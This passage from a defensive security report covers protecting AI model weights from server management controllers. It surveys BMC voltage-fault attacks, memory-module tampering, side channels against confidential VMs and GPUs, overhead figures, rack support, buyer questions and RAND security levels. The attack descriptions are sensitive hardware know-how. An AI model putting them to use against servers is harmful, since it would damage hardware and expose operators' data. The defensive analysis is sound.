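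They also raised the regulator's output to about 2.84 volts, above the processor's maximum of 1.52. This permanently destroyed two processors, each within seconds. Encryption doesn't prevent this, and an attacker with root on a rented server could use it for extortion.

Two other Supermicro X11 boards accepted voltage commands that crashed them, and Chen and Oswald believe that all of Supermicro's 11th generation is affected. On an ASRock board, the E3C246D4I-2T, they could not set a precise voltage, but they could cut the processor's power until someone disconnected the mains to recover it. Intel told them that its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on SGX.

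Supermicro was looking into fixes for the X11 boards when the paper came out, so owners may want to ask whether it released any. The X12 board that Chen and Oswald tested already resisted the attack. Its BMC filtered messages to the regulator and accepted only signed firmware, and the host had no direct connection to the regulator.

That protection looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because flaws in Supermicro's signature checks could let an administrator replace the BMC software that contains the filter. Chen and Oswald warned that unknown flaws might remain in the update process, but they did not test replacing the software this way.

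PMFault tested a small Xeon from an older generation and no GPU, so it does not prove that a BMC can break TDX or SEV-SNP. The risk is still worth taking seriously. Intel uses an SGX enclave to sign TDX reports, and an attacker who got the signing key could forge a report for an unprotected machine. In 2021, researchers used voltage changes to extract secrets from AMD's security processor, which SEV relies on. That attack required connecting equipment to the board, but so did earlier attacks on SGX's power supply, before PMFault showed that a BMC could carry them out.

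Attestation would not detect the attack because, according to Chen and Oswald, SGX cannot report the BMC's firmware or whether the BMC can reach the voltage regulator. They want regulators with hardware voltage limits and processors that monitor their own supply. Intel has described such monitoring for critical parts of its systems, and a buyer can ask whether it covers the processor in question.

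### Attacks on current protected memory

Gu and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 on breaking AMD's SEV-SNP and two on breaking Intel's TDX, from 2025 and 2026. Most of the attacks need software running on the host with the hypervisor's privileges. For example, *CounterSEVeillance* and *TELESCOPE* use the processor's performance counters, which record events such as completed instructions, to infer what a protected virtual machine is doing.

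A BMC cannot run such an attack by itself, because its software runs on a different chip. But an attacker with a BMC login can start an operating system of their choice on the host, which the reports would not show, and wait for the owner to start a confidential virtual machine there. A published technique could then work if the processor's firmware is out of date or its maker has no fix.

These attacks leak data slowly. As with direct reads of host memory, that hardly matters if the attacker can copy the encrypted files from shared storage and needs only the key. This is a good reason to keep restricting who can read the encrypted files and to use a different key for each version of each model.

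Of the four papers on AMD, *BadRAM* describes the attack closest to what a BMC could do alone. It changes the module size recorded in a small chip on the memory module, so that two addresses lead to the same memory. The researchers used brief physical access, but Moore found that some HPE BMCs can rewrite the same kind of data, even for an ordinary User account. Operators of AMD servers should ask the maker whether the BMC can write to these chips. AMD has released firmware that checks for the attack at start-up, and the key service should require it.

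NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through timing or similar signals, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A vendor may therefore decline to treat a side-channel attack as a flaw.

### What researchers found inside the GPU's protection

NVIDIA publishes little about how its protection works, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, the open parts of the driver and their own experiments. Their experiments used one H100 GPU, the generation before Blackwell, in a server with AMD processors.

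The researchers first tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. Their program tried to read all of them, about 4.2 million addresses. Nearly 8% returned a value with confidential mode off, and 1,042 addresses, or 0.02%, did with it on. The researchers could not find out what those 1,042 registers do, and they want NVIDIA to document them.

Gu and colleagues then examined six paths that carry data between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of most messages but leaves some information about them in unprotected memory. An attacker on the host can see when commands are sent and could reorder, repeat or drop some of them. How long large transfers take also gives some indication of their size. None of this exposes the weights, but it means the protection against tampering is incomplete. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA.

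The most important path for theft is the one weights take to the GPU, and the researchers could say least about it. Weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, whose main parts are closed-source. The researchers expected the data to be encrypted but listed the path's security as unknown. Later measurements support their expectation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a test that moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the virtual machine. Decryption calls covered 8.44 gibibytes, so the software was decrypting at least as much as it moved.

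The H100 has a bigger gap in its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted for speed. A model too large for one GPU sends intermediate results over those connections, so anyone who could intercept them at the NVLink switches could read them. Blackwell GPUs added NVLink encryption.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with and without protection. They work for Confidential.ai, so independent replication would be useful, but their method is careful and they published unflattering results too. The other two studies used the older H100 or imitated the encryption in software.

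| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one B200, unmodified serving software | 35–39% |
| Inference on one B200, patched and well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four B200s, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight B200s, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Inference on one H100 that keeps swapping models | 31–41% lower throughput |
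| Training on four GPUs, encryption imitated in software | 8.7 times slower on average |

The gap between 35% and 1% comes from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, because it crosses an encrypted channel. Software that sends 181 commands for each step of generating text incurs this delay 181 times. If it records the whole step once and replays it as a single command, nearly all the added time disappears. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

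When a job runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic becomes the larger source of overhead. Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step.

The H100 figure is converted from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which found throughput 45–70% higher without protection. The tests swapped models in and out of a single GPU, and encryption slowed loading most. A service that loads a model once and keeps it on the GPU would lose far less throughput. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second into each GPU. At that rate, a one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs needs around 13 seconds for this last stage.

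Lee and colleagues' alarming figure for training probably overstates the slowdown on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption to run on the GPUs. It made training GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, 41.6 times slower on four GPUs. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown to about three times. Blackwell has encryption built for NVLink, which probably explains most of the difference from the 10–13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured.

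Neither study measured training across many servers, where traffic leaves NVLink and passes through the processors' protected memory. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck there. If a 10,000-GPU cluster had only the same percentage overhead as eight GPUs, protected training would use up the equivalent of 1,000 to 1,300 GPUs, and well-configured inference about 300. The actual overhead for a large training run is unknown, so it makes sense to start with inference, which is also where copies of a finished model stay in memory longest.

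### Support at rack scale

Many of the racks that labs have bought in the past two years cannot keep weights encrypted from the BMC this way. NVIDIA's comparison of its server processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace, the processor in GB200 and GB300 racks. Step 2 in the list above requires a protected processor, so it is impossible on these racks regardless of what their Blackwell GPUs support, and their BMCs stay in the trusted computing base. Eight-GPU Blackwell servers with a suitable Intel processor, like the one Asad and Grunseid tested, support the full scheme.

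NVIDIA's next processor, Vera, supports it. NVIDIA advertises protection across the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and VentureBeat reports that every bus in the rack is encrypted, including NVLink. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) said the first systems from NVIDIA's partners would arrive in the second half of 2026. The rack is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, which also names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and others as adopters of NVIDIA's confidential computing. It is unclear from that list which of them offer confidential computing on Vera Rubin.

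All of this comes from NVIDIA or from reports of its announcements. Gu and colleagues had to run their own experiments to find the H100's leaks, and nobody has published a comparable study of the new rack. StorageReview describes ASTRA, a feature of the rack's BlueField-4 cards, as a single control point for provisioning and isolating machines. A single control point is also useful to attackers, and NVIDIA should be able to tell customers what ASTRA can do to a protected virtual machine.

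### Questions for a buyer

A vendor's statement that a machine "supports confidential computing" leaves most of this open. These questions get closer to whether the BMC can reach the weights:

1. Which processor and GPU models, in which firmware versions, run a confidential virtual machine with all the GPUs we need? A protected GPU beside an unprotected processor is not enough.
2. Is traffic between GPUs encrypted on NVLink, and between servers on the ordinary network? The answer should name the mode, since Protected PCIe leaves NVLink open.
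3. Can the BMC, the HMC or any card on the management bus change the voltage of the processor or the GPU? If so, is there a limit in the hardware that no firmware can lift?
4. Can the BMC rewrite the identity data of the memory modules, and does the processor's firmware check for it?
5. What do the signed reports cover, and who sets the minimum versions? The buyer should be able to refuse an old release even if the vendor still considers it genuine.
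6. Who runs the key service, on what hardware, and who can reach that hardware's BMC? If the cloud provider runs it, the buyer is still trusting the provider.
7. Which published attacks on this processor have no fix, and which does the maker consider out of scope?
8. What does protection cost on our own software and at our own scale? Each machine should restart between runs. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose real cost was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

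The buyer should also ask for a demonstration on a spare server. After the vendor loads a test model, the buyer uses the BMC to turn off the GPU's confidential mode and restarts the server, then uses the BMC to install the previous GPU firmware and restarts it again. The key service should refuse to release the key after each restart.

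## What owning the building changes

On servers that cannot encrypt their memory against the BMC, which include NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, whoever administers the BMC can get at the weights. A lab that rents such servers has to trust its provider's staff, so moving to a site of its own looks like a solution. The argument that the attack surface stays whoever owns the site has four premises:

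1. A large cluster needs remote, low-level management.
2. The controllers come inside the servers, so anyone who buys the servers gets them.
3. The controllers' chips and firmware come from a few suppliers, so a new site may well have the old site's flaws.
4. The controllers run beneath the operating system, out of reach of the host's security software.

All four claims are largely true, so a lab that owns its building still has BMCs to defend. Its risk may differ, though, because risk also depends on who can log in, from where, and how soon someone fixes a flaw.

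### How much remote management a cluster needs

Hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, according to the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

If a whole cluster waits ten minutes while a technician walks to a failed server and restarts it, one failure a day would waste 0.7% of the cluster's time. One failure an hour would waste 17%, which no operator would accept. Spare servers that are already running would remove much of this loss, and a single failure would barely affect a cluster that serves many small jobs.

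Firmware updates are a weaker reason to keep a management network than they seem, because a lab with 10,000 GPUs can afford to do them by hand. Updating its 1,250 servers at an hour each, six times a year, takes 7,500 hours, or about four full-time technicians. But those technicians would handle every server that holds the weights, so the lab would reduce the risk from its network while increasing the risk from its staff.

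A big training cluster needs a network to manage its servers, but that network does not have to extend beyond the building. According to Chamorro and Weekly, each of Cloudflare's out-of-band networks is accessible only within its own data centre, and administrators must reach it through jump boxes. A lab with its own site can go further and put the administrators' desks inside the building.

### Controllers that come with the servers

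Cloudflare points out that every server has a BMC, regardless of who made it. The number of controllers per server is also growing. AMI's *The $7 Trillion Control Problem* names NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network cards as an example of parts that increasingly ship with their own BMC. AMI sells BMC firmware and has an interest in making the subject sound important, but a buyer can check this claim against the hardware guide.

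Removing the BMC is not realistic on a standard server, since it also manages power and cooling. The operator can unplug its network cable, which stops other machines from reaching it over the out-of-band network. However, the BMC remains reachable through the host interface and any shared port, and the operator loses remote power control.

### The few suppliers

ASPEED makes the BMC chips on many servers. AMI sells MegaRAC, the firmware that many server makers adapt, and OpenBMC is the open-source alternative. A flaw in any of these can appear under several brands:

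| Where the fault was | Flaw | Products or makers concerned |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips | CVE-2019-6260 | Servers running OpenBMC, AMI or Supermicro firmware, including a Quanta model at Cloudflare |
| AMI's MegaRAC | CVE-2024-54085 | AMD, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta use MegaRAC in some products |
| OpenBMC | IPMI login flaws disclosed in September 2026 | Supermicro, Intel, Google and NVIDIA build on the code, and each has to confirm which products are affected |
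| U-Boot, a bootloader used with OpenBMC | CVE-2024-57256 and CVE-2024-57258 | NVIDIA's DGX B200 |

More than a dozen server makers use AMI's firmware, according to Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*. Eclypsium warned in 2023 that two earlier MegaRAC flaws could expose millions of devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. That is an estimate of potential exposure, and nobody has shown that attackers broke into anything like that many devices.

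The two U-Boot flaws were in a bootloader that one project maintains, inside firmware based on another, in a server that NVIDIA sells. Cybersecurity News reports that NVIDIA's firmware guide for that server, the eight-GPU DGX B200, lists both flaws and provides patched firmware. An operator who follows only NVIDIA's bulletins learns of such a flaw when NVIDIA announces it, which may be long after the bootloader's developers announced it.

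Dell and HPE use their own BMC firmware, iDRAC and iLO, in their main server lines, so a flaw in MegaRAC does not affect those servers. Both have had flaws of their own, though, as Moore's findings for Dell and the iLOBleed malware in HPE's iLO4 showed. Choosing a vendor therefore changes which firmware flaws a buyer may be exposed to, but does not rule them out.

The concentration among suppliers helps attackers, who can find a flaw in one company's server and use it against a lab that bought another brand. It also means that a lab that leaves a provider for security reasons may buy servers with the same firmware. It makes little difference inside one cluster, because 1,250 identical servers share every flaw anyway.

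### Beneath the operating system

Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant for AI data centres, because firmware is highly privileged and persistent. This premise is the best supported of the four, and it does not depend on who owns the server.

The out-of-band switches count the traffic that a compromised BMC sends, so Eclypsium overstates the problem when it writes that network monitoring is blind to one. Eclypsium sells products for finding compromised firmware, so its description of the alternatives deserves some caution. Access to the switches' records does depend on ownership, because a customer who rents a server normally cannot see them.

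### Passwords, staff and patches

The strongest objection is that most BMC break-ins depend on things the site's owner decides, such as whether to keep factory passwords. Lava recovered two factory passwords at a GPU rental company, whose customers could not have changed them because they had no authority to configure the BMCs. A lab on its own site sets the passwords, decides who can reach the out-of-band network, and doesn't inherit servers from unknown customers.

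Owning the building gives a lab much more opportunity to secure its controllers, but the lab may not use it. Moore found HPE controllers with factory passwords at 84 organisations, most of which presumably owned the machines. A provider may also be better at securing controllers than the lab. The security testers who found Supermicro's e-mail settings flaw in 2026 work for CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, and few labs employ people who search BMC firmware for flaws.

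Insiders are still a risk when a lab owns the site, but they are the lab's own administrators instead of the provider's, and the lab can vet, watch and dismiss them. The lab gains less if it hires the provider's former staff to run the new building.

Owning the building helps least with patching. A lab with its own site can schedule updates without waiting for a provider to finish with other customers, but it still cannot install a fix that the server maker has not released. TechSpot noted that there was no guarantee a hardware vendor had released a fix for the 2025 MegaRAC flaw. Cloudflare, too, owned its affected Quanta servers but still needed Quanta to supply the patch.

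### Operators that write their own firmware

Cloudflare then announced a move from its vendors' proprietary BMC firmware to OpenBMC, which would let it build its own firmware, use its own certificates and patch critical flaws faster. Chamorro and Weekly describe the proprietary firmware as less transparent and more cumbersome to maintain. Cloudflare already had manufacturers build servers to its specifications, and it says it now deploys a customised version of OpenBMC for each type of server.

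Chamorro and Weekly also planned to extend secure boot to the BMC, using newer BMC chips and separate security processors. The hardware would check the signature on Cloudflare's own BMC firmware before the host's firmware loads. An operator with its own signed BMC firmware can refuse old versions, change its signing keys and remove features it doesn't need without asking a vendor.

This is the best answer to the third premise, and it shortens the wait between a fix and its installation, but it does not remove the shared code. Any operator that builds on OpenBMC had to check its own version when Moore's company disclosed the login flaws in September 2026. Even Google, which designs many of its own servers and a security chip, Titan, that checks their firmware, builds on OpenBMC, according to Network World. But such an operator can fix its copy the same day if it has engineers who know the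 code.

A lab that buys NVIDIA's systems cannot control its management firmware as fully as Cloudflare does. Even if NVIDIA let a lab replace the firmware on a DGX B300's main BMC, the server's other three controllers (the HMC and the two BlueField BMCs) would still run NVIDIA's firmware. Companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google, can control more of the firmware, but most labs buy their hardware.

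Writing firmware also makes the lab responsible for everything a vendor's firmware team does, for each server model, for as long as the servers run. A small team could probably manage that for one or two models, but with ten it would be safer to pay the server maker for faster fixes.

### Switching functions off

In normal operation, a cluster needs power control, sensor readings and logs from its BMCs. It needs the remote console, virtual media and changes to boot settings mainly during installation and repair. The owner can turn off these last three functions between repairs, along with IPMI and the host interface, which blocks or slows many attacks that start from a login.

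This leaves fewer ways into a BMC and reduces what a stolen login can do. It does less against an attacker who already runs code on the controller, because the chip is still connected to the host's flash and, on some boards, to the host's memory. Only a different board design would remove those connections. Anyone with administrator rights can switch a disabled menu item back on, so the daily check of each BMC's settings has to cover it.

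Customers who rent servers can't make these changes themselves, though they can ask for them. A provider may refuse to switch off the remote console because its support staff use it every day.

### Three arrangements compared

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between the users of an AI service, the owner of the model and the operator of the data centre. A lab that runs its own site is both owner and operator, so it no longer has to trust a separate operator with its weights. It has to trust its hardware suppliers, who are not one of the three parties, whether or not it runs the site.

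The table shows the usual arrangements for a rented bare-metal cluster (whole physical servers that other customers may have used before), a dedicated cluster that a provider runs for one lab, and a lab's own site. A contract can change many entries in the first two columns.

| Question | Rented bare-metal cluster | Dedicated cluster run by a provider | Lab's own site | Does ownership change it? |
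|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds BMC administrator rights? | The provider | The provider, sometimes with the lab's approval for each use | The lab | Yes |
| Who installs patches? | The provider, on its own schedule | The provider, at times agreed with the lab | The lab | Yes |
| Who can inspect the firmware? | The provider; the lab sees the reports it is given | The provider, and the lab if the contract allows it | The lab, with a programmer on the flash chip | Yes |
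| Who runs the out-of-band network? | The provider, often for several customers | The provider, possibly on separate switches | The lab | Yes |
| Who used the servers before? | Possibly other customers | Nobody, if the servers are new | Nobody, if the servers are new | Only against a rented cluster |
| Who writes the controllers' firmware? | The server maker and its suppliers | The same | The same, unless the lab builds its own | Rarely |
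| Who has to release a fix first? | The server maker | The server maker | The server maker, with the same exception | Rarely |
| What can a BMC administrator do to the host? | Restart it, change its start-up and replace its firmware | The same | The same | No |

The first four rows are the reason to own a site or to negotiate hard with a provider. Where the hardware supports it, encrypting the weights so that the operator can't read them makes these rows matter less.

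### What RAND asks for at this layer

The most detailed public benchmark for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that consulted about 30 security and AI experts. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand. BMC is not in the report's list of abbreviations, but several of its general rules apply to management controllers:

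| Level | Attackers it should stop | Requirements that apply to controllers |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Security updates within 21 days, including firmware; every network device visible and tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Critical updates within 7 days; hardware makers reviewed for security; no machines with weights shared with other organisations |
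| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Source-code audit of all hardware; a cap on data leaving the protected area; no access for third parties |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware built by the lab or recommended by a highly reliable source; formal proof that critical components are correct |

The 15-day patch schedule for 1,250 servers meets the SL2 deadline, but a lab would need the five-day emergency schedule to meet the SL3 one. RAND also calls for machines that miss the deadline to lose access. For a GPU server, that could mean removing it from any job that uses valuable weights.

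A provider can meet SL2 and perhaps SL3. RAND accepts the physical security of standard cloud data centres at SL2. At SL3 it asks that any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material be as secure as the lab itself. A provider's BMC administrators would count as such staff. The lab also needs a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of its staff if that is more.

Ownership starts to matter a great deal at SL4. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't provide the isolation this level requires, though a more specialised one might. It rules out any cloud arrangement that doesn't give the lab's hardware at least a separate room. Third parties may never access the weights or the protected area, so a provider's technician with a BMC login would break the rules, since the login can give access to both.

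RAND suggests a hardware-enforced cap on all data leaving the protected area, set at about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, which a single 1-gigabit management port could send in under seven minutes. Monitoring BMCs from outside the area would alone exceed the cap, since reading 1,250 of them once a minute would leave only 76 bytes for each reply. The monitoring system and the administrators' gateway therefore have to be inside the protected area, which RAND allows to be a whole data centre. Remote administration by a provider or a vendor doesn't fit this design.

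Owning the building is not enough for SL4. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in source-code auditing. In a GPU server, these parts contain management controllers. OpenBMC's public code makes the main BMC easier to audit, but the lab still has to verify that the board's firmware was built from that code. To audit proprietary firmware, it needs the maker's cooperation. RAND's experts disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

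RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (summer 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. They would have strictly separated systems, minimal features and data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. A BMC needs traffic both ways to take a command and confirm it, so administrators would have to work on the BMCs' side of any diode. Running a fixed set of software would also leave fewer updates to install.

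In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. It now says that SL5 inference sites can be built with proven technology, though limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them less suited to general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim does not cover training clusters, which would still need another solution.

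Guo and Tomlinson name BMCs as a threat in their draft. They rely on NVIDIA's study of MegaRAC for the vulnerabilities and propose general measures, such as hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and human approval of critical actions. They leave the building, the staff and the supply chain to separate work, and say there are no established standards yet for AI data centre security. The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026, so the draft may still change.

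### Terms and evidence to ask for

Without such a standard, a provider's certificates provide little information about its BMCs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has examined where existing standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, make assumptions that don't hold for AI training sites. A lab should therefore put its requirements for this layer into the contract.

When renting bare-metal servers, a lab can ask for:

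- The serial numbers of its servers, and a commitment not to swap or share them during the rental.
- A firmware inventory of every controller at handover, with signed attestation reports where the hardware supports them. Cybersecurity News notes that such an inventory doubles as audit evidence when a tenant asks what state the hardware was in. The lab, rather than the provider, should choose the random number in each report.
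- Permission to run the host interface test. The lab already has root on the server, and the provider only has to compare the BMC's accounts before and after.
- A daily record of BMC logins, power commands and firmware updates on its servers. The lab can compare it with its own list of host restarts, which the provider does not control.
- RAND's patch deadlines, counted from the server maker's release, and the right to stop paying for servers that miss them.
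- Prompt notice, for example within 24 hours, of any compromised controller on the same out-of-band network, including those in other customers' servers.

In a dedicated cluster, the lab is the only customer and can ask for more:

- Separate out-of-band switches and management servers, which no other customer's equipment can reach.
- A gateway where the lab's staff approve each administrator session, and which sends its logs directly to the lab.
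- The right to choose servers at random and read their flash with a programmer, and to run its own scans of the out-of-band network.
- The names of everyone with BMC administrator rights, including vendors' support engineers, and notice when the list changes.

The lab could also hold the BMC passwords itself and leave the provider to handle cables, cooling and broken parts. The lab would give a technician a password for one repair and change it afterwards. It would then control the BMC administrator rights, as on its own site, without buying a building. But somebody at the lab would have to be on call day and night, because the provider could not fix a server's firmware without them.

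On its own site, the lab negotiates with the server maker instead:

- A list of the chip, firmware base and version in every controller, so that the lab can tell within an hour whether a new MegaRAC, OpenBMC or U-Boot flaw concerns it.
- A deadline for passing on suppliers' fixes, and a support period as long as the lab expects to run the servers.
- Complete flash images and reference hashes for each release, and access to the source code for an independent audit.
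- The country and company that made each controller. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a US policy institute, wants the Commerce Department to map these supply chains and discourage sourcing of components from China. Until somebody does that, the maker is the only practical source.

A lab renting eight servers has little bargaining power, and a provider may refuse most of the first list. The lab can still run the host interface test if the provider permits it, and keep its most valuable weights off servers whose provider won't say who can log in to the BMCs.

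A lab that owns its building also takes on the contractors who maintain its power and cooling. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which attackers entered the network through the air-conditioning system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. Those contractors need the same access limits as the server vendors' engineers.
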